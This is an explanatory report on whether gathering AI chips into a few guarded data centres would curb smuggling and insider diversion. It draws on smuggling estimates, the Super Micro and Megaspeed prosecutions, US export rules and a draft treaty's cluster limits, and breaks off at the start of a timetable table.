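# Does centralising AI chips in a few secured sites reduce smuggling and insider threats?

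## What centralising AI chips means and what it is meant to prevent

Centralising AI chips means placing them in fewer physical sites. Several proposals for governing AI would gather the most powerful chips into a small number of guarded data centres that outsiders can inspect. Supporters hope this would make the chips harder to smuggle and the monitoring harder for insiders to defeat. No government or treaty body has carried out a large programme of this kind, so the argument for it rests on smuggling cases, security studies, arithmetic and the record of nuclear material.

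### AI chips, clusters and sites

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100 or the newer B200. One H100 draws about 700 watts, similar to the consumption of an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Developers of the largest models link thousands of chips into a cluster, a set of AI chips that can work on one task. The chips in a cluster are usually close together because communicating over distance is less efficient, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) also counts chips in different places as one cluster if they work as a single system.

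Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number an H100 can perform. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The boundary of a site is partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or operator and, as a rule of thumb, are less than 10 km apart. A single site in its statistics may therefore have several buildings to guard.

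### Why governments track chips, and what they can monitor

Sastry and colleagues attribute the interest in chips to four properties. Large-scale AI work needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes it detectable. Chips are physical, so a government can keep them from a buyer far more easily than it can stop people copying data, algorithms or trained models. Officials can count chips and calculate their capacity. Finally, very few companies make them. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

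The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which works only if the chips stay with permitted buyers. Diversion means passing chips, or the use of them, to someone who isn't allowed to have them. Smuggling is diversion in which the chips themselves are moved in breach of the rules. Diversion can also happen without moving the chips, as when a forbidden customer rents time on a chip abroad. Treaties that limit the training of AI models would face the same difficulty, since each party would want to know that the others had no hidden clusters.

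Monitored hardware means chips whose presence, location or use is checked by someone other than their operator. Presence is the easiest to check. Inspectors visit a declared site, which is a data centre that its operator has reported to a regulator or treaty body and opened to checks. They compare a random sample of chips with a registry and may leave cameras behind. For exported chips, officials or the supplier usually carry out an end-use check, a visit to confirm that the chips are where the buyer said they would be.

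Location verification checks where a chip is without anyone having to visit it. Trusted servers send signals to the chip, and the time it takes to respond shows the farthest it could be from each server. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip that proves its identity. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key can make another device respond in the chip's place.

Monitoring use means finding out what the chips compute. This requires separate checks because a chip that inspectors have counted in its correct rack can still be used to train a forbidden model. An operator might keep a record of its workloads and let a verifier rerun some of them. Inspectors might also restrict the data flowing in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips can be used to answer users' questions but not efficiently used in a large training run.

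### Fewer buildings, fewer operators, fewer countries

People use "centralisation" for at least three changes, and one can happen without the others.

Centralisation can reduce the number of buildings that hold AI chips. A government might order chips moved from hundreds of server rooms into ten large data centres, so that fewer places need guards and monitoring equipment. Scher and Thiergart make this case for centralisation within a country.

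Centralising can also mean having fewer operators. An operator hires the staff, controls physical access and keeps the inventory, so with fewer operators, a regulator has fewer sets of records to check. But a merger between two operators reduces their number without moving any chips, and one company may run sites on several continents.

Finally, chips can be kept in fewer countries. Scher and Thiergart favour this too, because a treaty then needs the cooperation of fewer governments, and they note that export controls already push in that direction. However, more than one government can have power over a site. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value, a stand-in for computing capacity. The US government can regulate those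 companies, while the local government has authority over the land, the power supply and the people on site.

The proposals for guarded sites would change where chips are kept, but not necessarily who owns or uses them. Scher and Thiergart compare this to cloud computing, in which many customers work remotely on chips in a provider's buildings. The industry already separates ownership from use on a large scale. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Physical concentration can still make control of the chips easier to seize, since an owner whose chips are in someone else's building depends on whoever controls access to it. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through computing hardware.

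### The question as MIRI posed it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that favours an internationally coordinated halt to the development of the most advanced AI. In May 2025 it published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda of about 400 open questions. One is whether clusters of AI chips must be centralised, domestically or internationally, to reduce the risk of smuggling or illicit use. It falls under the broader question of how to ensure that monitored hardware stays monitored. Barnett and Scher's only argument for centralising is a conjecture that protecting data centres against "insider (national) threats" might require security so demanding that only a few locations could have it.

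The bracketed word "national" changes the problem, because data centre security ordinarily means protecting the operator from thieves and disloyal staff. A national insider could be an employee working for a foreign intelligence service, or it could be the country where the site stands. Scher and Thiergart's earlier study makes the second reading plausible, since it treats well-resourced states as the main adversary. Strong physical security helps against thieves, but a government that wants to break an agreement may control that security.

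Barnett and Scher also grouped smuggling with forbidden use of chips, although the two need different remedies. If no chip can leave a site, none can be smuggled out, but the site's operator may still run forbidden work there.

MIRI has since leaned towards centralisation. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require all but very small clusters to be kept in monitored facilities. Notes to a similar draft treaty, on the website of the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, recommend centralisation because present chips are not secure enough to monitor remotely, though it might be unnecessary if there were other ways to monitor them. On that reasoning, the need for centralisation could disappear as chips improve.

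### Four adversaries

Whether centralisation helps depends on who is trying to break the rules. Three of the four adversaries below are insiders, meaning they abuse access they were given.

The smuggling network consists of brokers, front companies and shippers who obtain chips through apparently lawful sales and pass them on, so it may never need to break into a data centre. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, about 3% of the world's stock.

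Disloyal insiders are employees, contractors or suppliers' staff who have a badge or password and act against the employer's wishes. They might carry chips out, switch off a camera or falsify an inventory. Alone or with a few accomplices, they can reach only part of a site, and honest colleagues may notice what they are doing.

If a site's operator is dishonest, its staff may be following orders when they mislead an inspector, so vetting them for loyalty to the company achieves nothing. Press reports have raised suspicions about Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. They suggest that its Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported, but they do not establish where the missing chips went.

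The host state is the government of the country where a site is located. It controls the police and the border, can change the law, and can compel an operator to cooperate or expel foreign inspectors. It can also work through the other adversaries, by recruiting an employee or buying from smugglers.

### How concentrated AI chips already are

Commercial pressure has produced a good deal of centralisation without any treaty. The largest sites by computing capacity, on Epoch AI's figures from late November 2026, are these:

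| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

All five are in the United States. Epoch AI calculates that the record computing capacity for a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024 it was only 100,000 H100-equivalents. Larger sites are under construction. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will have a power capacity of 2,263 MW by 2028.

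Epoch AI tracks 99 sites. Its *Methodology* puts their share of the world's AI computing capacity at 46% as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The five largest sites account for 28% of the tracked sites' power capacity. If computing capacity is spread roughly as power is, those five hold about 13% of the world total, with a range of 8% to 22% based on the confidence interval.

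Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone holds around a quarter of the capacity sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* A regulator could reach most of the world's AI chips through these five companies, but would still have many sites to visit because the companies spread their chips across them.

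The distribution of chips by country is less certain, because Epoch AI's ownership data do not cover where chips are located and its list of sites leans towards the United States. China's leading sites appear to be much smaller than those in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

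The most important figure for a plan to gather up scattered chips is the share of chips in small clusters, which nobody has measured well. The 54% of capacity outside Epoch AI's list can't be treated as that share, because the list mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and covers foreign sites less fully. Epoch AI cautions that data centres under 100 MW are easy to miss and could add up to a significant amount. But these data centres can still be large, since a 100 MW site would hold nearly 120,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's ratio of chips to power.

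Claims about how many chips are in very small clusters are mainly expectations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) acknowledges that some chips go to individuals and small research groups, but expects the "vast majority" to end up in large systems. Scher and colleagues reach a similar view by fitting data on known clusters with a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold most of the chips and a long tail of small ones holds the rest. This conclusion is plausible given the size of the leading sites, but the data covers only known clusters, and small ones are the easiest to miss.

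### Fewer doors, and more behind each

The intuition in favour of centralisation is that fewer sites are easier to guard. Every site needs a perimeter, cameras, vetted staff and inspectors who know the building, and many of these costs are the same however many chips the site holds. A regulator with 100 inspectors can post one at each of 100 sites or 20 at each of five. Twenty inspectors can work in shifts and check one another's counts, while a lone inspector can't be on duty around the clock and may be open to a bribe. Scattered sites also vary in how well they are run, and a smuggler needs only one that is run badly.

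The argument against centralisation is that each site holds more chips, so a breach can lose more. Suppose a regulator oversees a million chips, and every site has a 1% chance each year of a breach that loses everything inside. With 100 equal sites, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 63%, and each breach loses 10,000 chips. With five sites, the chance falls to about 5%, but each breach loses 200,000. The average loss is 10,000 chips a year in both cases. Centralisation lowers that average only if better guarding makes a breach of each site less likely, and it makes each breach twenty times larger. The assumption that a breach loses everything fits a host state that seizes a site with troops better than it fits a disloyal employee, who can take only a limited number of chips from a site of any size.

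## Where smuggled chips leave the supply chain

In the largest chip-smuggling case so far, US prosecutors allege that servers went to China soon after the manufacturer delivered them, and that inspectors later saw fake servers in a rented warehouse. If so, the chips never reached the buyer's data centre, and better guards there would have made no difference. How much centralisation could reduce smuggling depends on how many chips are diverted before they reach a data centre and how many are taken from a working one.

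### From factory to resale

Nvidia designs its chips and pays contract manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (Forlini, 2026) describes the next steps. Nvidia typically sells the chips to server makers, which build them into servers and racks and sell the finished systems to companies that run data centres. The sale may go through a distributor or broker. The buyer is then supposed to install the servers, in its own building or in rented space, and use them or rent them out, but some buyers resell them instead.

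Nvidia knows less about who has its chips each time they are resold. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee in December 2026 that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from the "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Huang has an interest in placing the problem far from his company. Several cases involve distant buyers, but prosecutors have also accused a co-founder of a server maker and a manager at Nvidia.

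Chips can be diverted even at the factory. In 2024, analysts took apart an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, and found that TSMC had manufactured part of it. TSMC had made matching chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. The suspected diversion took place through an order for new chips, before they were built into servers.

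### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimates that a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the AI computing capacity in China. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country, not chips abroad that Chinese customers rent remotely.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from evidence of chips leaving the lawful supply chain and once from evidence of chips reaching users in China. The two estimates should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip goes through both steps.

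The diversion model starts from a table of allegations made in indictments and news reports in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI reduced the figures to allow for false or exaggerated reports, then scaled them up to account for undiscovered cases. The scaling depends on the detection rate, the share of diverted chips that investigators or journalists have discovered. Epoch AI assumed a rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, although one of its notes gives the upper end as 60%. If the known cases amounted to 150,000 H100-equivalents, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.5 million at 10%.

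No one has measured how often chip smugglers are caught. Epoch AI based its assumed detection rate partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier shipments.

The resale model multiplies the estimated number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, since it expects only about 82% of smuggled chips to pass through brokers.

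The diversion model gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale model gives 700,000. Epoch AI combined them, giving more weight to the diversion model, which draws some of its evidence from indictments with specific quantities. The rough agreement between the models is encouraging, but the resale model takes much of its structure and several inputs from a 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI's agreement with that study is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent investigations would be.

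The allegations behind the diversion model also vary widely in size. Epoch AI's table has twelve entries, totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them, for the server maker Super Micro (about 141,000) and the cloud company Megaspeed (about 111,000), make up 89% of the total. The other ten range from about 10,000 H100s linked to a company called Aperia down to six older chips carried by a college student. Any conclusion about where most chips leave the supply chain therefore depends largely on the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations.

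### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, to China (Justice Department, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was the company's co-founder, a board member and a senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

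Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. It allegedly worked with the defendants to produce false records for Super Micro and to send servers on to China. The only specific amount prosecutors give for servers sent to China is at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. But the indictment, as Epoch AI quotes it, alleges that Company-1 could not have stored or used everything it was buying, and that most of the servers it ordered for the defendants went to China.

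Super Micro checked for the servers in an August 2025 audit, and the US Commerce Department later did its own inspection. According to the Justice Department, the defendants prepared for the audit by filling storage sites with thousands of non-working replica servers. They allegedly reused some of these to try to pass the government's inspection, and surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing them. The deception was possible partly because the inspectors were visiting a warehouse, where nobody expects a server to be switched on. In a working data centre, an inspector could have asked the staff to run a program.

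On 8 December 2026, prosecutors published a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one and adds a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who heads a Chinese electronics company. Shao allegedly financed purchases of servers and coordinated their shipment to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the scheme served Megaspeed and its customers, among others.

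The new allegations also describe how a supplier's block on a customer can fail. Super Micro says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025 (The Straits Times, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw then told a broker to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed (Farrell, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). Liaw also allegedly pressed Super Micro's compliance staff, who had raised concerns about suspicious purchases, to "speed up their compliance review" (Gulf News, *Nvidia chip diversion*, 2026).

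Sun is the only defendant to have pleaded guilty, admitting in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao remain at large. Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals", nor Megaspeed. Sun's plea is strong evidence of a conspiracy, but it doesn't establish the $2.5 billion figure or what Liaw, Chang and Shao did.

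### Megaspeed and the danger of counting chips twice

The evidence against Megaspeed began with about 50,000 chips missing from an inventory. Bloomberg's investigation, which Epoch AI relied on, found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but that Nvidia's staff had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI listed the difference in its table but allowed that Megaspeed may have diverted none of the chips, since they may be in a warehouse that nobody visited.

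Nvidia's account has changed. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but gave no number, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia had also told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, two of which said they held no Megaspeed hardware. Huang testified that Megaspeed had refused to let Nvidia's staff look inside some boxes during a site visit, as Forlini reports.

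Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to its spokesman, or in July, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang. But in November 2025 the company still brought about $787 million worth of Nvidia hardware into Malaysia, including no fewer than 17,544 GB300 chips, according to the country's trade records. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliated firms to the Entity List, which means they need a licence to buy American goods. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

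In its April 2026 table, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as different companies. The dates support that view, since Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025, yet it was still auditing Company-1's purchases that August. Epoch AI also noted reports that Megaspeed bought its chips from Nvidia and another server maker, Aivres, which would have kept the two entries separate.

The December indictment weakens that separation, because prosecutors now allege that the Super Micro defendants were supplying Megaspeed. The same server could be counted twice in the table, once among the Super Micro servers sold to Company-1 and again among Megaspeed's missing imports. But no public document gives the number of diverted Super Micro servers meant for Megaspeed.

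The 1,000 servers ordered through the Japanese company would contain about 8,000 chips, since Nvidia-based servers commonly hold eight each. That is a tenth of the chips in the Super Micro entry or a sixth of those in the Megaspeed entry. Even these may not have been counted twice, because the $2.5 billion figure covers purchases by Company-1 and the Japanese company was a different buyer. In the extreme case, where every missing Megaspeed chip was also in the Super Micro entry, the table's total would fall from 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000. It remains unknown whether any of the same chips appear in both cases, though the cases now overlap in the people and companies involved.

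### Exporters, brokers and suppliers' staff

In a case from October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, a US exporter who owns a technology company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Prosecutors allege that he used false paperwork and shipped the goods through third countries, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold the equipment to the Chinese government.

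Epoch AI's table doesn't include Lui, who was arrested five months after it was published. If he shipped the servers before 2026, his case is an example of the undiscovered smuggling that the detection rate is meant to account for. At $300 million, it would also be larger than any of the ten smaller entries for which Epoch AI gives a value.

Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 over servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The prosecutors say 74 servers reached China, 16 of them by direct shipment, and another 56 never left Taiwan, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*. One defendant is an Nvidia manager whom prosecutors call the "key figure" in authorising the release of the chips. Two former Super Micro employees were also among those arrested. If the charges are correct, some of the insiders worked for the suppliers and did not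 need access to a data centre.

Other prosecutions concern buyers and brokers. In July 2026, Singapore added fraud and money-laundering charges against four people and brought new charges against four companies in a case about servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips (Hsiao, 2026, *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*). The United States brought a second case in March 2026 against people outside Super Micro who had allegedly tried to send the company's servers to China (CRN, *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). One of the smaller cases in Epoch AI's table, involving Hao Global, has led to a plea deal. Epoch AI believes the 1,776 H100s in that case reached China.

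Once chips are in China, selling them is legal. Wall Street Journal reporters counted more than 70 distributors in 2024. One vendor told the New York Times that companies were ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. According to Epoch AI, smuggled systems can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Resale is the easiest stage for journalists to observe, but US officials have no power to recover the chips in China.

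### Would fewer sites have stopped them?

The table below sorts the cases by the stage at which the chips apparently left the permitted route. It assumes that a regulator had reduced the number of data centres but left the rules on buying and delivering chips unchanged.

| Stage | Main case | Legal position | Would fewer sites have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Sophgo's orders from TSMC | Sophgo placed on the US Entity List in 2025 | No |
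| Supplier's staff | 74 servers from Taiwan | Nine people charged | No |
| Exporter | Lui, over $300 million | One person charged | No |
| Front company | Super Micro, $2.5 billion in orders | One guilty plea; three others charged | No |
| Cloud operator | Megaspeed, about 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's inventory | Investigation under way; company not charged | Perhaps |
| Working data centre | No clear case | None | Yes, if the guards were honest |
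| Resale in China | Dozens of vendors | Resale is legal in China | No |

Megaspeed, a suspected smuggler, also appears to have been a genuine cloud company, since Nvidia found tens of thousands of its chips installed or stored. It was an official Nvidia partner too, so a programme that moved chips into a few large sites might well have approved it to run one. Inspectors would then have had fewer buildings and warehouses to visit, which would have made the missing chips harder to explain. They would still have needed an independent record of what the company had bought. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg found that Nvidia's count of the chips its partners had sold to Megaspeed was 50,000 too low.

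The evidence fits reasonably well with the idea that most losses occur before chips reach a genuine site. The Super Micro entry makes up half of the capacity in Epoch AI's table, and prosecutors allege that those chips went to China without being installed anywhere else. Megaspeed makes up another 39%, and nobody has established where its missing chips were last. Even if all of them came out of working data centres, half of the alleged losses would still have happened before the chips reached one. The remaining 11% consists largely of chips obtained by exporters, brokers and individual buyers.

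The case closest to a loss from an installed system involved 2,400 chips, less than 1% of the table's total. A broker known as William arranged a $120 million order so large that Nvidia insisted on an on-site inspection to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the chips as diverted. The case suggests that a single inspection, even at the right site, doesn't keep chips there.

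The available evidence may understate how many chips are taken from working data centres. Most of it comes from trade documents, indictments and interviews with brokers, which reveal false sales more readily than the removal of chips from racks. Data centre operators also have good reason to report thefts by strangers but to hide their own removal of chips.

Smugglers have been able to order new chips through apparently lawful purchases, which is easier than taking installed ones from a guarded building. If regulators closed that route while Chinese buyers were still paying well above the manufacturer's price, chips already in data centres would become a more attractive target. Site security could then matter much more than past cases suggest.

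### Tying delivery to a known site

Centralisation would have stopped the Super Micro scheme only if it had changed how chips are sold. Suppose that server makers could deliver only to data centres on an official register, and that someone independent of both buyer and seller had to confirm each arrival. Company-1's rented warehouse would not have qualified, and a server sent directly to China would have had no confirmed delivery, regardless of its paperwork. Front companies would also have been less useful, because they would have needed a registered data centre to receive chips.

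A register of this kind could work as well with 500 sites as with ten. Most of the protection would come from the control on delivery, which a government could introduce without moving any chips. Moving all existing chips into ten buildings would not by itself stop brokers from buying new ones, because the number of sites is a separate choice from the number of companies in the chain of sale.

Fewer sites would still make a register easier to run. A server maker's compliance staff could know ten addresses and the people responsible for them. A new address would be unusual enough to justify a visit before the first shipment, and an order for more chips than a site could power would stand out. A fake address would attract less attention among thousands of approved ones. This is a prediction, since no country has tried such a system with AI chips.

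It would also leave two weaknesses. First, the Taiwan charges concern people who allegedly released chips from inside the supply chain, so the independent checker would need records from the factory and the server maker as well as the data centre. Second, a shorter chain of sale involves fewer unknown companies but relies more on each one that remains, and a large operator on the register could deceive the regulator about its own stock.

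### Small orders and large operators in the export rules

Since late 2023, US rules have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China and some 40 other countries, or to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Singapore and Malaysia were not among those countries, a gap that front companies exploited. A company there that wasn't controlled from China could generally buy thousands of chips without a licence, provided the exporter had no reason to suspect a forbidden use.

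In October 2024 the Commerce Department created a faster way for large data centres to obtain chips in countries where licences were required. To become a "validated end user", an operator had to submit to a review of its security and customers and agree to on-site inspections. Once approved, it could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The government now scrutinised the place where the chips would be used instead of each order.

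The Biden administration extended this approach to most of the world in January 2025 with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule. It required licences for exports almost everywhere, with exemptions for close allies and small orders. The small-order allowance was 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" per buyer per year. A chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,824, so the allowance was about 1,700 H100s.

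The rule limited most countries outside the group of allies to about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027, but small orders did not count towards the limit. A company with national approval could install far more, roughly 320,000 advanced chips in a country over two years, if it met the security and reporting requirements. The rule therefore favoured large, inspected operators for most of the growth in capacity, but left small buyers a lightly supervised way to get chips.

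The administration argued for the allowance on the grounds that the great majority of orders were small and that these came largely from universities, hospitals and research organisations. Reviewing them all would have taken officials away from the large orders, where most of the chips were. The drawback of giving each buyer an allowance is that one buyer can get a larger total by posing as several.

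The Super Micro entry in Epoch AI's table is equal to about 83 annual allowances, so a single front company could not have bought that many chips without a licence. Four of the twelve entries would have fitted within one allowance, and Hao Global's 1,776 H100s exceeded it only slightly. Sending those chips to China would still have been illegal, but the initial purchase might not have drawn a licensing officer's attention. The allowance looks like a reasonable trade-off because small cases make up so little of the known total, unless large networks had responded by splitting their orders.

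On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and not enforce it, so the rule's requirements were never tested. The Commerce Department issued guidance the same day on how exporters could recognise possible diversion. One warning sign was a data centre that could not confirm it had the power, cooling or space to run the servers it was ordering, which fits prosecutors' description of Company-1.

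By late 2026, US controls on physical shipments depended mainly on the destination and the buyer's identity. Exports of advanced chips to China still required licences, although in January 2026 Commerce began reviewing some applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The Entity List names particular companies. The government usually refuses licences to sell to them, and they also struggle to obtain spare parts and updates (Stanciuc 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). But a listing works only if the seller knows who the real buyer is, and prosecutors allege that Liaw used a Japanese company to hide the real buyer from Super Micro. Neither the Entity List nor the 2025 guidance requires chips to be delivered only to registered data centres.

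## Moving scattered chips into large sites, and the chips left outside

Controls on new chip deliveries would not cover chips that companies, universities and smugglers already have. To supervise those, a government would need to find them and move the ones in small clusters to larger sites. The fullest plan for this is Article V of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement for a hypothetical coalition of countries led by the United States and China.

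### What Article V would require

Article V covers any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB in total. Chips belong to the same set if they are in one place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task. Three servers with eight H100s each would count if they were in the same building.

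Each country would have 120 days to find these clusters and gather them in declared sites. Each would also give the coalition's technical body a register of the chips, listing their locations, types and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the technical body could order it to use fewer.

Most chips would probably stay where they are. Scher and colleagues would let data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents keep operating under private ownership, provided they could be fitted with security and monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips to a larger site, but could still use them remotely. The plan is less definite about clusters between 1,000 and 10,000. Anyone could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside the system, as long as they didn't link them to other chips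 or rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring.

### Why the limit is 16

The limit on clusters follows from the draft's limits on training. Countries would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run uses half of that, so 16 H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, they would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore do a small training run, but a forbidden one would be impractically slow. The limit also would not affect hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

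Some critics think a limit of 16 H100s is far too low. The largest known training runs in late 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take 16 H100s about 1,000 years. One critic proposed a limit of about 64. Even if better methods cut the computation needed to a tenth, 64 H100s would take about 25 years to match those runs.

This objection is sound if the aim is to stop people from repeating the largest training runs of 2025. But Scher and colleagues want a ban that starts 500 times lower, at 10^24 operations, which 64 H100s could reach in six months. They set the threshold low because nobody can predict which capabilities a run of a given size will produce.

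A limit of 16 could also become too high over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and let the technical body lower the limit if necessary. A government that only wanted to prevent smuggling would not need such a low limit, because small cases make up little of the known smuggling total.

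### Where chips could go missing

Owners would first report their chips. Some owners might leave chips out or report none, so governments would check the reports against several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors.

Sales records identify the official buyer, who may not have the chips. In the Super Micro case, the records would have led investigators to Company-1, which prosecutors say was a front for buyers in China. Sales records can also be incomplete, as Nvidia's were for Megaspeed. Older chips may have changed hands several times, and an owner who has sold some illegally can claim that they broke and were scrapped. Under the draft, a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. That would close the loophole for registered chips, but not for chips said to have broken before the register existed.

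Investigators would have to find the chips that owners hadn't reported. They could use satellite images, electricity data, interviews with technicians, undercover purchases and tips from whistleblowers. Electricity data is a good clue only for large sites. Before cooling, 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts, while 100 draw 70 kilowatts and 16 draw about 11 kilowatts. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because such centres may be hard to detect. Tracking works best for new chips, since investigators can follow them from the factory.

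Moving servers out of locked rooms would expose them to movers, drivers and warehouse staff who never had access to them before, which is the kind of exposure centralisation is meant to end. Most known diversion has taken place in commercial traffic of this kind. The draft would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval for each transfer, and would let inspectors watch. The technical body could also demand chain-of-custody records showing who held the chips at each point. Advance notice would help inspectors, but more people would also know when a valuable cargo was due to travel.

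Whether moving small clusters is worth the risk depends heavily on how carefully the chips are transported and how badly they were guarded before. Suppose, for illustration, that 200,000 H100s are spread over 2,000 clusters. Moving them all in 120 days would take about 17 shipments a day, and losing 1% of the chips in transit would mean losing 2,000. If better security at the new sites cut annual losses from 0.5% to 0.1%, it would save 800 chips a year and take two and a half years to make up for the chips lost in transit. AI chips typically have a working life of only a few years, so many would be near retirement by then. If only 0.1% of the chips were lost in transit, making up for them would take three months.

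When the chips arrived, inspectors would need to confirm that they were the ones that had been sent. Counting boxes would not be enough, because the Super Micro case involved replica servers. Inspectors could compare serial numbers and switch the servers on, but only if the site had room for them. Scher and colleagues expect that gathering the chips could take longer than locating them, because countries might have to build more data centre space. A strict deadline could leave thousands of chips switched off in warehouses, where fakes are harder to spot.

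### The timetable and its drawback

Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could break the training limit fastest. The table shows their timetable and how hard they think each size of cluster would be to find. These are judgements, since nobody has tested how many small clusters a national search would miss.

| H100-equivalents in cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Deadline for registration | Difficulty of finding it |
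|---|---|---|---|
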